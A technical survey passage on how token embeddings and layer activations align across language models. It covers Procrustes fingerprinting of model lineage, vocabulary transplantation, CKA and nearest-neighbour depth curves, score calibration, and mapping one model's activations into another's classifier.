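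Most Llama 3 unembedding vectors scored high. Lee and colleagues report the same trend for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and the input embeddings of Llama 3, so both exceptions from the first test show agreement here. The results may differ because the two tests weight token pairs very differently. A table for 20,000 tokens contains about 200 million distinct pairs, nearly all of them unrelated words. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, random vectors have cosines that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.016. If most unrelated tokens are scattered like this, and differently in each model, the correlation over all pairs will be low even when "Nissan" is close to "Toyota" in both.

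The third measurement falls between these two. For each token, Lee and colleagues took the 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of their variance, a number they call the token's intrinsic dimension. In GPT-2 medium, it is 508 for "56" (whose neighbours are other numbers), 577 for "police" and 635 for the fragment "oit", compared with about 605 for a random vector. Over 500 tokens, the intrinsic dimensions correlated well between models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but poorly between Gemma 2 models. In Gemma 2, the agreement therefore seems to hold for a token's closest neighbours but weaken over the wider neighbourhood.

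### Why untied input matrices differ more

Measurements by Lopardo and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the Llama 3 result. After the first 20,000 training steps of an untied OLMo model with about a billion parameters, the rows of the input matrix still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix. Two models with different random starts would therefore keep much of that difference in their input matrices. The measurements cover only early training, so they don't show how far the input rows of a finished model such as Llama-3-70B have moved.

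Lopardo and colleagues attribute the difference to the output matrix's direct connection to the training loss. How often each row is updated also matters. The softmax involves every token in the vocabulary, so each step adjusts all output rows, while an input row changes only when its token occurs in the batch. In a tied model, the training signals from the input and output sides act on the same matrix. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo model and found that about 70% of the signal in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side.

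The tied matrix should then resemble an output matrix. To test this, they fitted maps between the tables of tied and untied models and measured the average cosine between each token's mapped vector and its target:

| From → to | No map | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied OLMo output → tied OLMo | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied OLMo input → tied OLMo | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Untied OLMo input → its own output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
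| Pythia-2.8B output → GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia-2.8B input → GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-2.8B input → its own output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both pairs of models, the untied output matrix is closer to the tied matrix than the untied input matrix is. A linear map can fit even unrelated vectors to some extent, so the absolute values need a baseline. If the map is fitted and scored on the same tokens, random vectors reach a cosine of about the square root of the width divided by the number of tokens. For Pythia-2.8B this is √(2,560/50,257), or 0.23. The untied input matrices score well above that, so they also share structure with the tied model, though less than the output matrices do.

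Lopardo and colleagues also trained the tied model with the input side's signal multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from one training run per condition.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input vector with its own output vector in several untied models and found the two largely orthogonal. The "no map" column above shows the same result, with a cosine of about 0. A rotation raises the cosine to about 0.45, so the input and output tables still have a partly similar layout.

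Findings about "the embeddings" of a tied model are therefore mostly about its output matrix. This applies to GPT-2, Gemma 2 and the small Llama 3 models in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, which leaves little evidence about input matrices specifically. No published study appears to compare untied input matrices between models with different vocabularies. The Pythia and GPT-Neo comparison comes closest because the two families have different tokenizers, but GPT-Neo's matrix is tied.

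### Shared axes as a sign of common ancestry

Zhang and Goldstein use stored vectors to detect whether one model descends from another, for instance through fine-tuning, pruning or further training. Their method also works for models with different tokenizers, and its first two steps are those of procedure A:

1. Take the embedding rows of the tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Compute the Procrustes rotation Q between the two sets of rows.
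3. Find the permutation matrix P closest to Q, that is, the reordering of coordinates with the largest c = Tr(PQᵀ).
4. Bound the probability that unrelated models would reach this c by chance.

The reasoning is that training has no incentive to rotate a model's whole residual stream, because doing so changes none of its outputs. A descendant should then keep its ancestor's axes, so Q is close to the identity, or to a permutation if somebody has reordered the coordinates to hide the copying. Two models with separate random starts should be related by an arbitrary rotation. For vectors of n numbers, the bound is

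p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2),

where the factor n! allows for the number of permutations tried. The largest possible c is n. With n = 896, the width of Qwen2.5-0.5B, c has to exceed about 102 before the result is significant at all.

The p-values for related and unrelated models are very far apart. On LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting copied models, the method classified every pair correctly, and any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same result. In a separate comparison, p was 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for Llama-3.1-8B and the 1B model that Meta pruned from it. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which have independent origins, showed no significant relation.

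The test checks whether two models use the same axes, which is a much stronger requirement than having the same geometry, so the embeddings of models it classifies as unrelated may still align. Suppose model B's embedding table were an exact copy of model A's, turned by a random rotation. The Procrustes map would fit perfectly, but Q would be no closer to a permutation than expected by chance, and the method would classify the models as unrelated.

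Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with small models supports this reading. They trained four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly, but models with different seeds did not, even when they had learned from the same text with the same tokenizer. Sharing data and a vocabulary evidently doesn't give two models a common set of axes, which is also why the cosines in the "no map" column are close to 0.

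In another experiment, which bears more directly on vocabularies, they deleted the tied embedding matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced it with a table of zeros for the vocabulary of GPT-NeoX. They trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens of text and compared the shared tokens' new rows with the deleted ones. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which is not significant. After 4.8 billion it was 254.6, and all 896 coordinates matched their old counterparts. It ended at 325.9, or 36% of the maximum. The other layers still worked in the old coordinates, so the new vectors had to fit them. This constraint doesn't apply to two models that have never shared any layers. A change of vocabulary therefore doesn't prevent shared tokens from returning to roughly their old positions, as long as the rest of the model is kept.

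### Transplanting a vocabulary

A functional test is to replace a model's vocabulary and see whether the model still works. In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Charles Goddard and Fernando Fernandes Neto give a base model the vocabulary of another model, the donor. Tokens that both models have keep their vectors from the base model. For a token that only the donor has, with donor vector v, the method works as follows:

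1. Set the remainder r equal to v.
2. Among all shared tokens, choose the one whose donor vector has the largest dot product with r, ignoring the sign.
3. Find the weights with which all the tokens chosen so far best reproduce v, by least squares.
4. Subtract that weighted sum from v to get the new r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until k anchors have been chosen.
6. Add up the same anchors' vectors in the base model with the same weights.

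In the earlier example, model A stores "cat" as (2, 0), "bus" as (0, 1) and "dog" as (2, 1). With A as the donor, the method first picks "cat" with weight 1, leaving a remainder of (0, 1), and then "bus" with weight 1, so "dog" is "cat" plus "bus". Model B stores "cat" as (0, 2) and "bus" as (−1, 0), so its new vector for "dog" is (−1, 2), the same as the rotation gave. If B instead stores "bus" as (−3, 0), the new vector is (−3, 2), the same as the least-squares map gave.

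Goddard and Neto justify the method by the approximate rotations that other researchers have found between embedding spaces, but the method doesn't strictly require a rotation. If any linear map connects the two tables, a weighted sum that is exact in one is also exact in the other. The kind of map matters only for the part of v that the anchors don't reproduce, because a rotation preserves the length of that error, while a general linear map may enlarge it.

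The chosen anchors often make sense. In Qwen 2.5, the Portuguese token " várias" ("several") is mainly a sum of " varias", " varios", " diversas" and similar words. The Chinese token for "reader" is a sum of "readers", "reader" and the Chinese word for "author", but also of "retail" and "visually".

The necessary comparison is with methods that use no information from the donor's vectors. One gives every new token a vector of zeros, and another gives every new token the mean of the base model's vectors. With 64 anchors, Goddard and Neto obtained these results without any retraining:

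| Donor vocabulary → base model | Test | Original | Matching pursuit | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → Mistral NeMo 12B | MMLU (%) | 64.5 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| | GSM8K (%) | 55.9 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| | WikiText (bits per byte) | 0.530 | 0.742 | 0.899 | 0.988 |
| Mistral NeMo → Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU (%) | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| | GSM8K (%) | 82.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
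| | WikiText (bits per byte) | 0.585 | 0.678 | 0.752 | 0.772 |
| Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3 1B | MMLU (%) | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| | GSM8K (%) | 6.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| | WikiText (bits per byte) | 0.661 | 0.716 | 0.718 | 0.717 |

MMLU consists of exam questions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Bits per byte measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

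The Qwen-to-Llama transplant, which Goddard and Neto present as a success, provides almost no evidence about alignment. About 86% of the tokens are shared and keep their old vectors, and using zeros for the rest does as well as matching pursuit on MMLU and almost as well on WikiText. The Llama-to-NeMo transplant is more informative because only about 54% of the tokens are shared. Matching pursuit avoids 55% of the MMLU loss and 43% of the WikiText loss that the mean vector causes. The relations among tokens in Llama 3's embedding matrix must therefore hold to some extent in NeMo's, even though different companies trained the two models with different tokenizers. They hold imperfectly, since the WikiText score is still 40% worse than the original. The procedure is written for a single embedding matrix, so the scores don't separate the loss on the input side from the loss on the output side.

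*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports an independent use of the method. Its developers replaced the 151,000-token vocabulary of three small Qwen3 models with a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 tokens. The models kept much of their performance on the harder benchmarks but became worse on an easier set that depends more on fluent language modelling. This matches the pattern in the table, where exam scores hold up better than text prediction.

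### Token vectors learned from co-occurrence

*TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) matches two vocabularies without using an embedding matrix. It splits the same corpus of web text, code and mathematics with both tokenizers, using a billion tokens by default. It then trains GloVe vectors for the tokens, which depend only on how often tokens occur near one another. Tokens in both vocabularies keep their stored parameters, and every other new token receives those of the old token with the most similar GloVe vector.

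One test of TokAlign replaced Pythia-1B's vocabulary with Qwen2's and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The original model's perplexity averaged 8.2 over 13 languages. Without retraining, it rose to about 120 with TokAlign, about 340 with ZeTT, which trains a separate network to predict the new vectors, and about 310,000 with FOCUS, which builds them from shared tokens. FOCUS also did far worse than vectors of zeros in tests by Goddard and Neto. A badly placed vector can evidently do more harm than a vector of zeros, probably because it takes probability away from the correct token in the output.

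In *TokAlign++*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) improved the matching with VecMap, a method for learning bilingual dictionaries by fitting a linear map between two sets of word vectors. They gave Pythia-1B the vocabulary of Gemma and measured the loss before any retraining. Matching tokens by plain cosine similarity between their vectors gave a loss of 10.73, not much better than the 12.5 from guessing evenly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. Matching them with VecMap gave 4.15. As with word vectors from different human languages, the token vectors contained the information needed for matching, but a linear map had to be fitted before they could be compared.

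The same paper compares these static vectors with hidden states. For the hidden-state version, Li and colleagues fed each old and each new token into Pythia as a short text and took the last layer's state at the final position. They used the result in place of the GloVe vector:

| Source of the token vectors | Loss before retraining | Average score after 1,000 steps, no examples | Average score after 1,000 steps, five examples |
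|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 4.36 | 48.78 | 48.58 |
| Last hidden state | 6.03 | 48.55 | 48.05 |
| Original Pythia-1B | – | 49.55 | 49.37 |

The scores are averages over six benchmarks. The loss of 4.36 comes from GloVe vectors trained on only 100 million tokens. Even so, the static vectors are clearly better at first, with a loss 1.67 lower, which corresponds to a perplexity about five times lower. After 1,000 training steps, the differences are a quarter of a point and half a point, and either method would work.

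This result provides little evidence about whether activations align better across models than stored vectors do. The old and new tokens went through the same model, so there was no second activation space to match. The tokens also had no surrounding text, so their states lacked the context that distinguishes an activation from a static vector. Averaging the states over positions gave a loss of 8.34, so the choice of position mattered as well. A last-layer state mainly encodes what is likely to come next and may therefore describe the token itself poorly.

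### Where token anchors fail

A shared string is a reliable anchor only if both models learned a vector for it. Lee and colleagues found tokens whose neighbour weights had a cosine of 0 between models, and they suspect that some of these tokens' rows are still close to their random starting values. They give " SolidGoldMagikarp" as an example of such an undertrained token. The problem may affect many rows. Li and colleagues report that their corpus of a billion tokens covered just over 90% of the five vocabularies they studied, so nearly a tenth of the entries may not have occurred in it. Such rows add noise to the fit and lower the test score. Excluding rare tokens reduces the noise and raises the score, but the score then applies only to common tokens.

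Other anchors, most clearly digits, have good vectors in both models but different uses. Llama 3 has 1,110 number tokens, one for every string of one, two or three digits, and splits "1234" into "123" and "4". Mistral NeMo and Qwen have only the ten single digits and split it into four tokens. All three vocabularies contain "4", but in Llama 3 it is either the whole number or the last digit of a longer one, while in the others it can appear anywhere in a number.

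Goddard and Neto attribute the collapse on GSM8K to this mismatch, and suggest that the method cannot rebuild a token such as "123" from unsuitable anchors. This may be true when Llama 3's vocabulary goes into NeMo, but it cannot explain the opposite case, in which Llama 3 1B receives Qwen's vocabulary. All ten digits are then shared tokens that keep their original vectors, yet GSM8K still falls from 6.8% to 1.4%, whether the other vectors come from matching pursuit, the mean or zeros. The model now receives numbers as sequences of digits that were rare in its training. When NeMo's vocabulary goes into Qwen, which splits numbers in the same way, the score falls by only about 6%. Even the mean vector does slightly better there, so the agreement on digits matters more than the method.

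Word fragments have the same problem. A tokenizer with a separate token for "utilize" uses "util" less often, and in different words, than one that builds "utilize" from pieces. Murphy and Brostow restrict their comparison of unembedding matrices across five tokenizers to dictionary words of more than three letters. This removes most such cases, but their results describe only a selected part of each vocabulary.

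A disproportionate share of the shared tokens are also common English strings. Goddard and Neto note that the overlap between Qwen and Llama 3 contains almost all the English tokens that matter for benchmarks such as MMLU. The same transplant lowered the MMLU score by only 0.3 points, but it lowered the score on XNLI, a test of logical inference in fifteen languages, from 40.9% to 34.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. A map fitted and tested on shared tokens can therefore score well and still be poor for the languages in which the two tokenizers differ most.

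Some apparent differences between vocabularies are only notational. Li and colleagues report that Pythia's vocabulary overlaps 6% with Gemma's and 33% with Llama 3's, but they count Gemma's "▁legend" and Pythia's "Ġlegend" as different tokens. Their matching procedure then pairs the two correctly, but unifying the space markers beforehand would have made them anchors from the start.

*TokSuite* describes a set of models with different tokenizers in which every shared token starts training with the same vector. This removes a source of random variation from comparisons of tokenizers. But it would distort a test of whether embeddings converge, because rows that start identical and move little will look alike at the end regardless of what the models have learned.

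*FUSE-ing Language Models* (2024) avoids most problems with fragments by treating whole words as the unit. It groups the input vectors of all tokens between two spaces and relates the groups across models, so "util" plus "ize" in one model can correspond to the single token "utilize" in another. This makes the map more complicated, because each word has as many vectors as it has tokens. The method also relies on spaces to find words, and Chinese and Japanese text does not put spaces between words.

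## How similarity between models changes with depth

Scores such as CKA need no fitted map, so researchers can compute them for every pair of layers in two models. They run both models on the same texts, record one activation per text at each layer, and arrange the scores in a grid, with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns. The scores for layers at equal relative depth form a depth curve. This curve rose towards the output when Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2, as one might expect, since the theoretical guarantees are strongest at the last hidden state. Four later studies of more varied models found no such rise. These four studies compared raw activations, while other layer sweeps fit a map or use vectors computed from the output's response to small changes in an activation.

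### Similar layers at similar depths

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 2,048 random texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news web pages. For each layer, they took the activation at each text's last token and found the 10 other texts with the closest activations by cosine distance. The score for two layers, called mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the average fraction of a text's 10 neighbours that the layers share. Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.005 (10/2,047).

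For an article on ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of their 10 neighbours. These texts have little to do with climbing, but many end with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6 neighbours. None of Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 were among its ten at layer 10, and Gemma's neighbours changed in a similar way.

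In all 276 pairs of models, pairs of layers near the diagonal of the grid scored higher on average than the rest. Wolfram and Schein compared each grid with 100,000 scrambled versions, which they built from the grid's 5 × 5 blocks because adjacent layers resemble each other. For every pair of models, at most 0.5% of the scrambled grids showed as large a difference.

They report that the best-matching layers are always at similar relative depths, but the rule is approximate. In one matched pair, layer 10 of Llama's 32 is 31% of the way through the model, while layer 20 of Gemma's 42 is 48%. Between Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, the early layers match almost one to one, and the larger model's long middle section corresponds to a few layers of the smaller. If layer 15 matches layer 15, for example, the relative depths are 19% and 47%. When models differ this much in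 depth, searching for the best layer is safer than calculating it from relative depth.

The score of the best match hardly varied with depth, so middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones. Picking the best of up to 80 layers cannot explain the flat curve, because scores for random neighbours vary so little that this selection raises the chance level by only about 0.001.

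### A shared phase in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took excerpts of 20 words, counting punctuation marks as words, from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile (a mixed collection of texts), ignoring sentence boundaries. For each excerpt, they used the activation at the last token.

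They first estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which activations vary locally, from the distances between near neighbours. The values were in the tens. In most of the models, the dimension rose to a peak that began at layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while OPT's peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words of the corpora removed most of the peak, and models at the start of training had none.

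To compare layers, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance. For each excerpt i, take its nearest neighbour j in space A and look up j's rank among i's neighbours in space B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank of j in B.

Δ is near 0 if the nearest neighbours in A are also the nearest in B, and near 1 if neighbours in A don't help predict neighbours in B. The study used sets of N = 10,000 excerpts and treated values up to 0.1 as low. That limit is generous, because Δ is 0.1 when an excerpt's nearest neighbour in A is, on average, only its 500th nearest in B.

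For every pair of models, low values, which indicate similarity, were concentrated where the two models' peaks in dimension intersect. Low values also occurred elsewhere, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that high dimension may be sufficient for similarity between models but not necessary. The measure depends on direction, and the peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the neighbours in other models better than the reverse. Linear CKA gave broadly similar results, but a measure of neighbourhood overlap, close to the one that worked for Wolfram and Schein, gave no interpretable pattern.

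As the dimension rose, probes became less accurate at recovering a sentence's length or which words it contained. Their accuracy at detecting two swapped words or an out-of-place noun reached or came close to its maximum in the peak layers. The layers that match best therefore hold less information about the exact wording, which may make them less dependent on how a tokenizer splits the text.

### Words in different contexts

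Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, took activations at a chosen word instead of the end of the text, averaging over the tokens of multi-token words. They used 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they took 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words and compared the geometry of a single word's activations across its passages. In the other, they put about 300 words into the same short prompts, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving w.", and compared the geometry of the different words' activations.

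Similarity was measured with a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. For most pairs of models, layers at the same relative depth scored above 0.7 throughout, with a modest drop near the end. Scores were lower at every depth when the words of the prompts were scrambled, and when the models were compared with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of static word vectors. The gap between real and scrambled prompts widened in deeper layers, so more of the similarity there depends on what the sentence means.

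They then tested whether context shifts a word's activation in the same way in different models. For about 1,000 words, they subtracted the activation in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: w.") from the activation in each of the other five prompts. No single direction describes these shifts, since the main direction within a model accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance.

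The relations among the shifts did carry over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a held-out word shifts in Llama-3.1-8B by averaging the shifts of other words in Llama. They weighted each word by how similar its shift in Qwen2.5-7B was to the held-out word's shift in Qwen. The predictions were positively correlated with the actual shifts in length and direction at 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth, while shuffled weights gave correlations near zero. Ministral 3 8B and Gemma-2-9B gave the same result. The procedure needs the held-out word's shift in Qwen, so it transfers the relations between shifts, not the shifts themselves.

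The CKA between each model's shifts and those of Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with the model's score on the MMLU exam. Its correlation with model size was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant.

### A steep fall on reasoning problems

Usama and Chang (2026) report a very different curve in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 14 instruction-tuned models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and computed linear CKA at the last token of the prompt for all 91 pairs of models. In each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode a question similarly but work out the answer in different ways.

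Other numbers in the same paper are hard to reconcile with this. Averaged by depth, CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer, 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep layers. Usama and Chang don't explain how they paired layers within a stage, or why the deep layers score 0.917 when the stage after the decision scores 0.274. The fall to 0.274 may depend on how they divided the layers. All the activations come from the prompt, so the finding doesn't cover generated text.

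They attribute the zero similarity at the embedding layer to the models' different vocabularies. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 14 models include four sizes of Qwen2.5 that share a tokenizer, and the six pairs among them should lift the average above 0.000. More likely, all prompts end in the same token, so every problem has the same static vector at that position and centring reduces it to zero.

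The most useful result in the paper is its baseline of untrained models with random weights. These had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, and their nearest neighbours also overlapped more (0.59 against 0.44). Usama and Chang attribute this to the shared architecture. Shared text probably contributes too. Even a random transformer mixes the vectors of a prompt's tokens, so prompts with many words in common will have similar activations in any such network.

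### Why the curves disagree

The four studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

| Study | Inputs per comparison | Position | Measure | Depth curve | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram and Schein | 2,048 web texts | Last token | Shared neighbours among 10 | Flat | 216 of 276 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10,000 excerpts | Last token | Information imbalance | Most similar in a middle phase | 10 of 10 |
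| Hu and colleagues | About 100 passages or words | The word itself | Corrected CKA | Above 0.7, slight drop at the end | 210 of 253 |
| Usama and Chang | 800 problems | Last prompt token | Uncorrected CKA | High, then a steep fall | 81 of 91 |

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so all four curves mainly describe cross-tokenizer pairs. None of the studies reports same-tokenizer pairs separately, so the tokenizer's effect on the curve remains unknown. The cross-tokenizer pair with the best evidence is Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Wolfram and Schein show that these two models are similar at matching depths, and Hu and colleagues show the same with a different method.

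An activation at the last token partly reflects how the text ends. Wolfram and Schein showed this with 2,048 strings of 100 random characters. Early and late layers of different models still shared many neighbours, because they grouped strings with the same final characters, such as "Uc". The middle layers did not match. On ordinary text, some of the similarity in the early and late layers may therefore come from the last few characters, and a similarity curve that stays flat across depth can combine different kinds of similarity.

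They also ran one model on English book passages and the other on German translations, which removes most of the overlap in wording. Similarity fell, and the middle layers became the most similar. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results and suggests that the middle phase would stand out more in other studies if they controlled for surface features.

Averaging over all tokens reduces the influence of the ending and gives more weight to general content. It can also change which layers look important. Valeriani and colleagues, who worked mainly on image and protein models and averaged over tokens, located the semantic information in a valley between two peaks of intrinsic dimension rather than in the first peak. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with their own results and think the different methods may explain part of the difference.

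**Outlier dimensions.** In many language models, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. Centring removes the part of such a value that is the same for all texts, but the part that varies can dominate CKA, which in effect squares each direction's variance. Suppose two models have 4,096 coordinates each. One coordinate is identical in both and has ten times the standard deviation of the others, and the remaining 4,095 are unrelated noise. With unlimited data,

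CKA = 10⁴ / (10⁴ + 4,095) = 0.71,

although the shared coordinate holds only about 2% of each model's variance. At twenty times the standard deviation, CKA is 0.98. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours would stay close to chance in the first case, because the noise in the other coordinates largely determines which texts are closest. An outlier that exists in only one of the models has the opposite effect and can hide real similarity. If outliers grow or shrink from layer to layer, the CKA curve follows them. None of the four studies reports how much of its scores comes from such coordinates.

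**Sample size and width.** The score that uncorrected CKA gives to unrelated activations depends on the width d and the number of items n. If all directions vary equally, it is about

d / (n + d).

For 800 problems and a width of 3,584, as in Qwen2.5-7B, the chance level of CKA would be 0.82 if activations varied equally in all directions. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the true chance level in Usama and Chang's study must be lower, but they don't report it. CKA is meaningless with very few items. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that all 14 models solved, but two unrelated sets of five vectors of this width could score as high.

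### Calibrated scores: shared neighbours, uncertain distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score. The hypothesis in their title comes from Huh and colleagues (2024), who argued that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable. Larger networks are usually also wider and deeper, and both properties can raise similarity scores by themselves. Width raises the chance level of CKA, as above. Depth matters when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because the maximum of many chance scores grows with their number. The correction has four steps:

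1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired items.
2. Shuffle the items of one model so that the pairs no longer correspond, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw CKA of 0.875 would become 0.84 if τ were 0.2, but 0.375 if τ were 0.8. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffle must apply to all layers of the model at once, and the maximum must be recomputed each time.

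Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They averaged the language models' activations over tokens and took the best pair of layers. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, whose chance level is only k/(n − 1) at any width, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

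After calibration, the models still increasingly matched on which items are neighbours. But a version of CKA that considers only very close items showed no alignment, so the models did not match on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore replace the original claim with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

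*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two hypotheses concern different levels of one ordering of similarity criteria. The Platonic claim is about the strictest criterion, but the evidence for it came from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. A high neighbour score, like the one Wolfram and Schein found at every depth, therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear map exists between two models. For example, points along a straight line and points along a loose spiral can have the same nearest neighbours, but no linear map turns the line into the spiral.

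The loss of global similarity may be specific to comparisons between text and images. Hu and colleagues applied the same calibration to pairs of language models, and CKA remained above 0.7. Their short prompts are a narrow sample, but the result is direct evidence that language models share more than local neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues also tested whether similarity increases with capability, which a high score alone does not show.

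Calibration corrects only for chance. Shuffling the pairs destroys both superficial agreement, such as a common ending, and deeper agreement, so both count as real similarity in the calibrated score. Detecting superficial agreement requires other baselines, such as the untrained models of Usama and Chang or the scrambled prompts of Hu and colleagues.

### Do individual axes match?

CKA and nearest neighbours don't change when one model's coordinates are rotated, so they cannot show whether individual coordinates correspond between models. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models and 627 sentences in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the pair's correlation on the rest. They then rotated one model's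 activations at random and repeated the procedure. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not affect the correlations.

Randomly rotating the axes slightly lowered the average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models, from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was only 0.021, but the correlation fell in all 12 comparisons. A copy of Pythia-160M trained from another random seed matched it better, at 0.30, and rotation lowered that correlation by about as much. These scores are averages over four relative depths, so they don't show how similarity changes with depth.

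The axes are thus not completely arbitrary, although theory permits any rotation. De Varda and colleagues mention two possible reasons. Some operations in a transformer act on each coordinate separately, and so does Adam, a common training algorithm. The effect is compatible with Zhang and Goldstein's negative result for models with different seeds, because their test could miss such a weak tendency. Most of the 0.27 remains after a random rotation, so it reflects shared geometry, and carrying a direction between models still requires fitting a map.

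### High similarity and what models do

Two models can score high on similarity and still behave differently. In the study by Usama and Chang, the average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. It was also higher on hard problems, which at most 4 of the 14 models solved (0.897), than on easy ones, which at least 10 solved (0.830). In mathematics, it was lower on the hard problems (0.76) than on the easy ones (0.89). The scores are uncorrected, and the sets of problems with matching and differing answers differ in size, which alone can shift CKA. However, the hard and easy sets are similar in size (201 and 224 problems), and comparing nearest neighbours shows the same difference between them.

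A property that can be read from two models' activations may have little influence on their output. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied them to the other models. The probes were 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Usama and Chang don't describe how they applied a probe to a model of a different width. When they removed the directions that the probes relied on, 1.5% of predictions changed, or 5.5% in a larger set of problems. This suggests that the models hardly use the information, though they might also hold it elsewhere in a form that a linear probe misses.

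The choice of texts can hide a difference in behaviour. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained further to follow requests. The two models were similar at all depths on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that contained instructions.

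## Whether one model's output head or probe can read another model's activations

Similarity scores compare two models' activations but don't show whether one model can use the other's. To test this, researchers map activations from a source model into a target model's space and pass them to a component that normally works on the target's own activations. The component may be a probe, the output head (the unembedding matrix), or all of the target's layers above some depth. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models*, got correct answers only from the last one or two layers. Chen and colleagues got usable results from middle layers. The two studies differ in which component read the activations and in whether the models shared a tokenizer.

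### Classifiers on mapped text embeddings

The simplest experiments by Gorbett and Jana use five embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text. Three are commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Cohere, and two are open models based on Qwen and Mistral. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of one model, the target, and fitted an affine map from the vectors of another model, the source, to the target's vectors on the same texts. They then applied the unchanged classifier to the source's mapped vectors for new texts.

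Across seven datasets and five pairs of models, accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points in 31 of 35 cases. On AG News, which has four news topics, Google's classifier scored 92.6% on its own vectors and 91.6% on OpenAI's mapped ones. Losses were larger on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The Mistral-based classifier's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 78.5% on vectors from the Qwen-based model. OpenAI's classifier had an even larger reported loss on MNLI, from 87.9% to 61.3%. This is probably a reporting error, because the classifier's accuracy on its own vectors is only 59.1% in another row.

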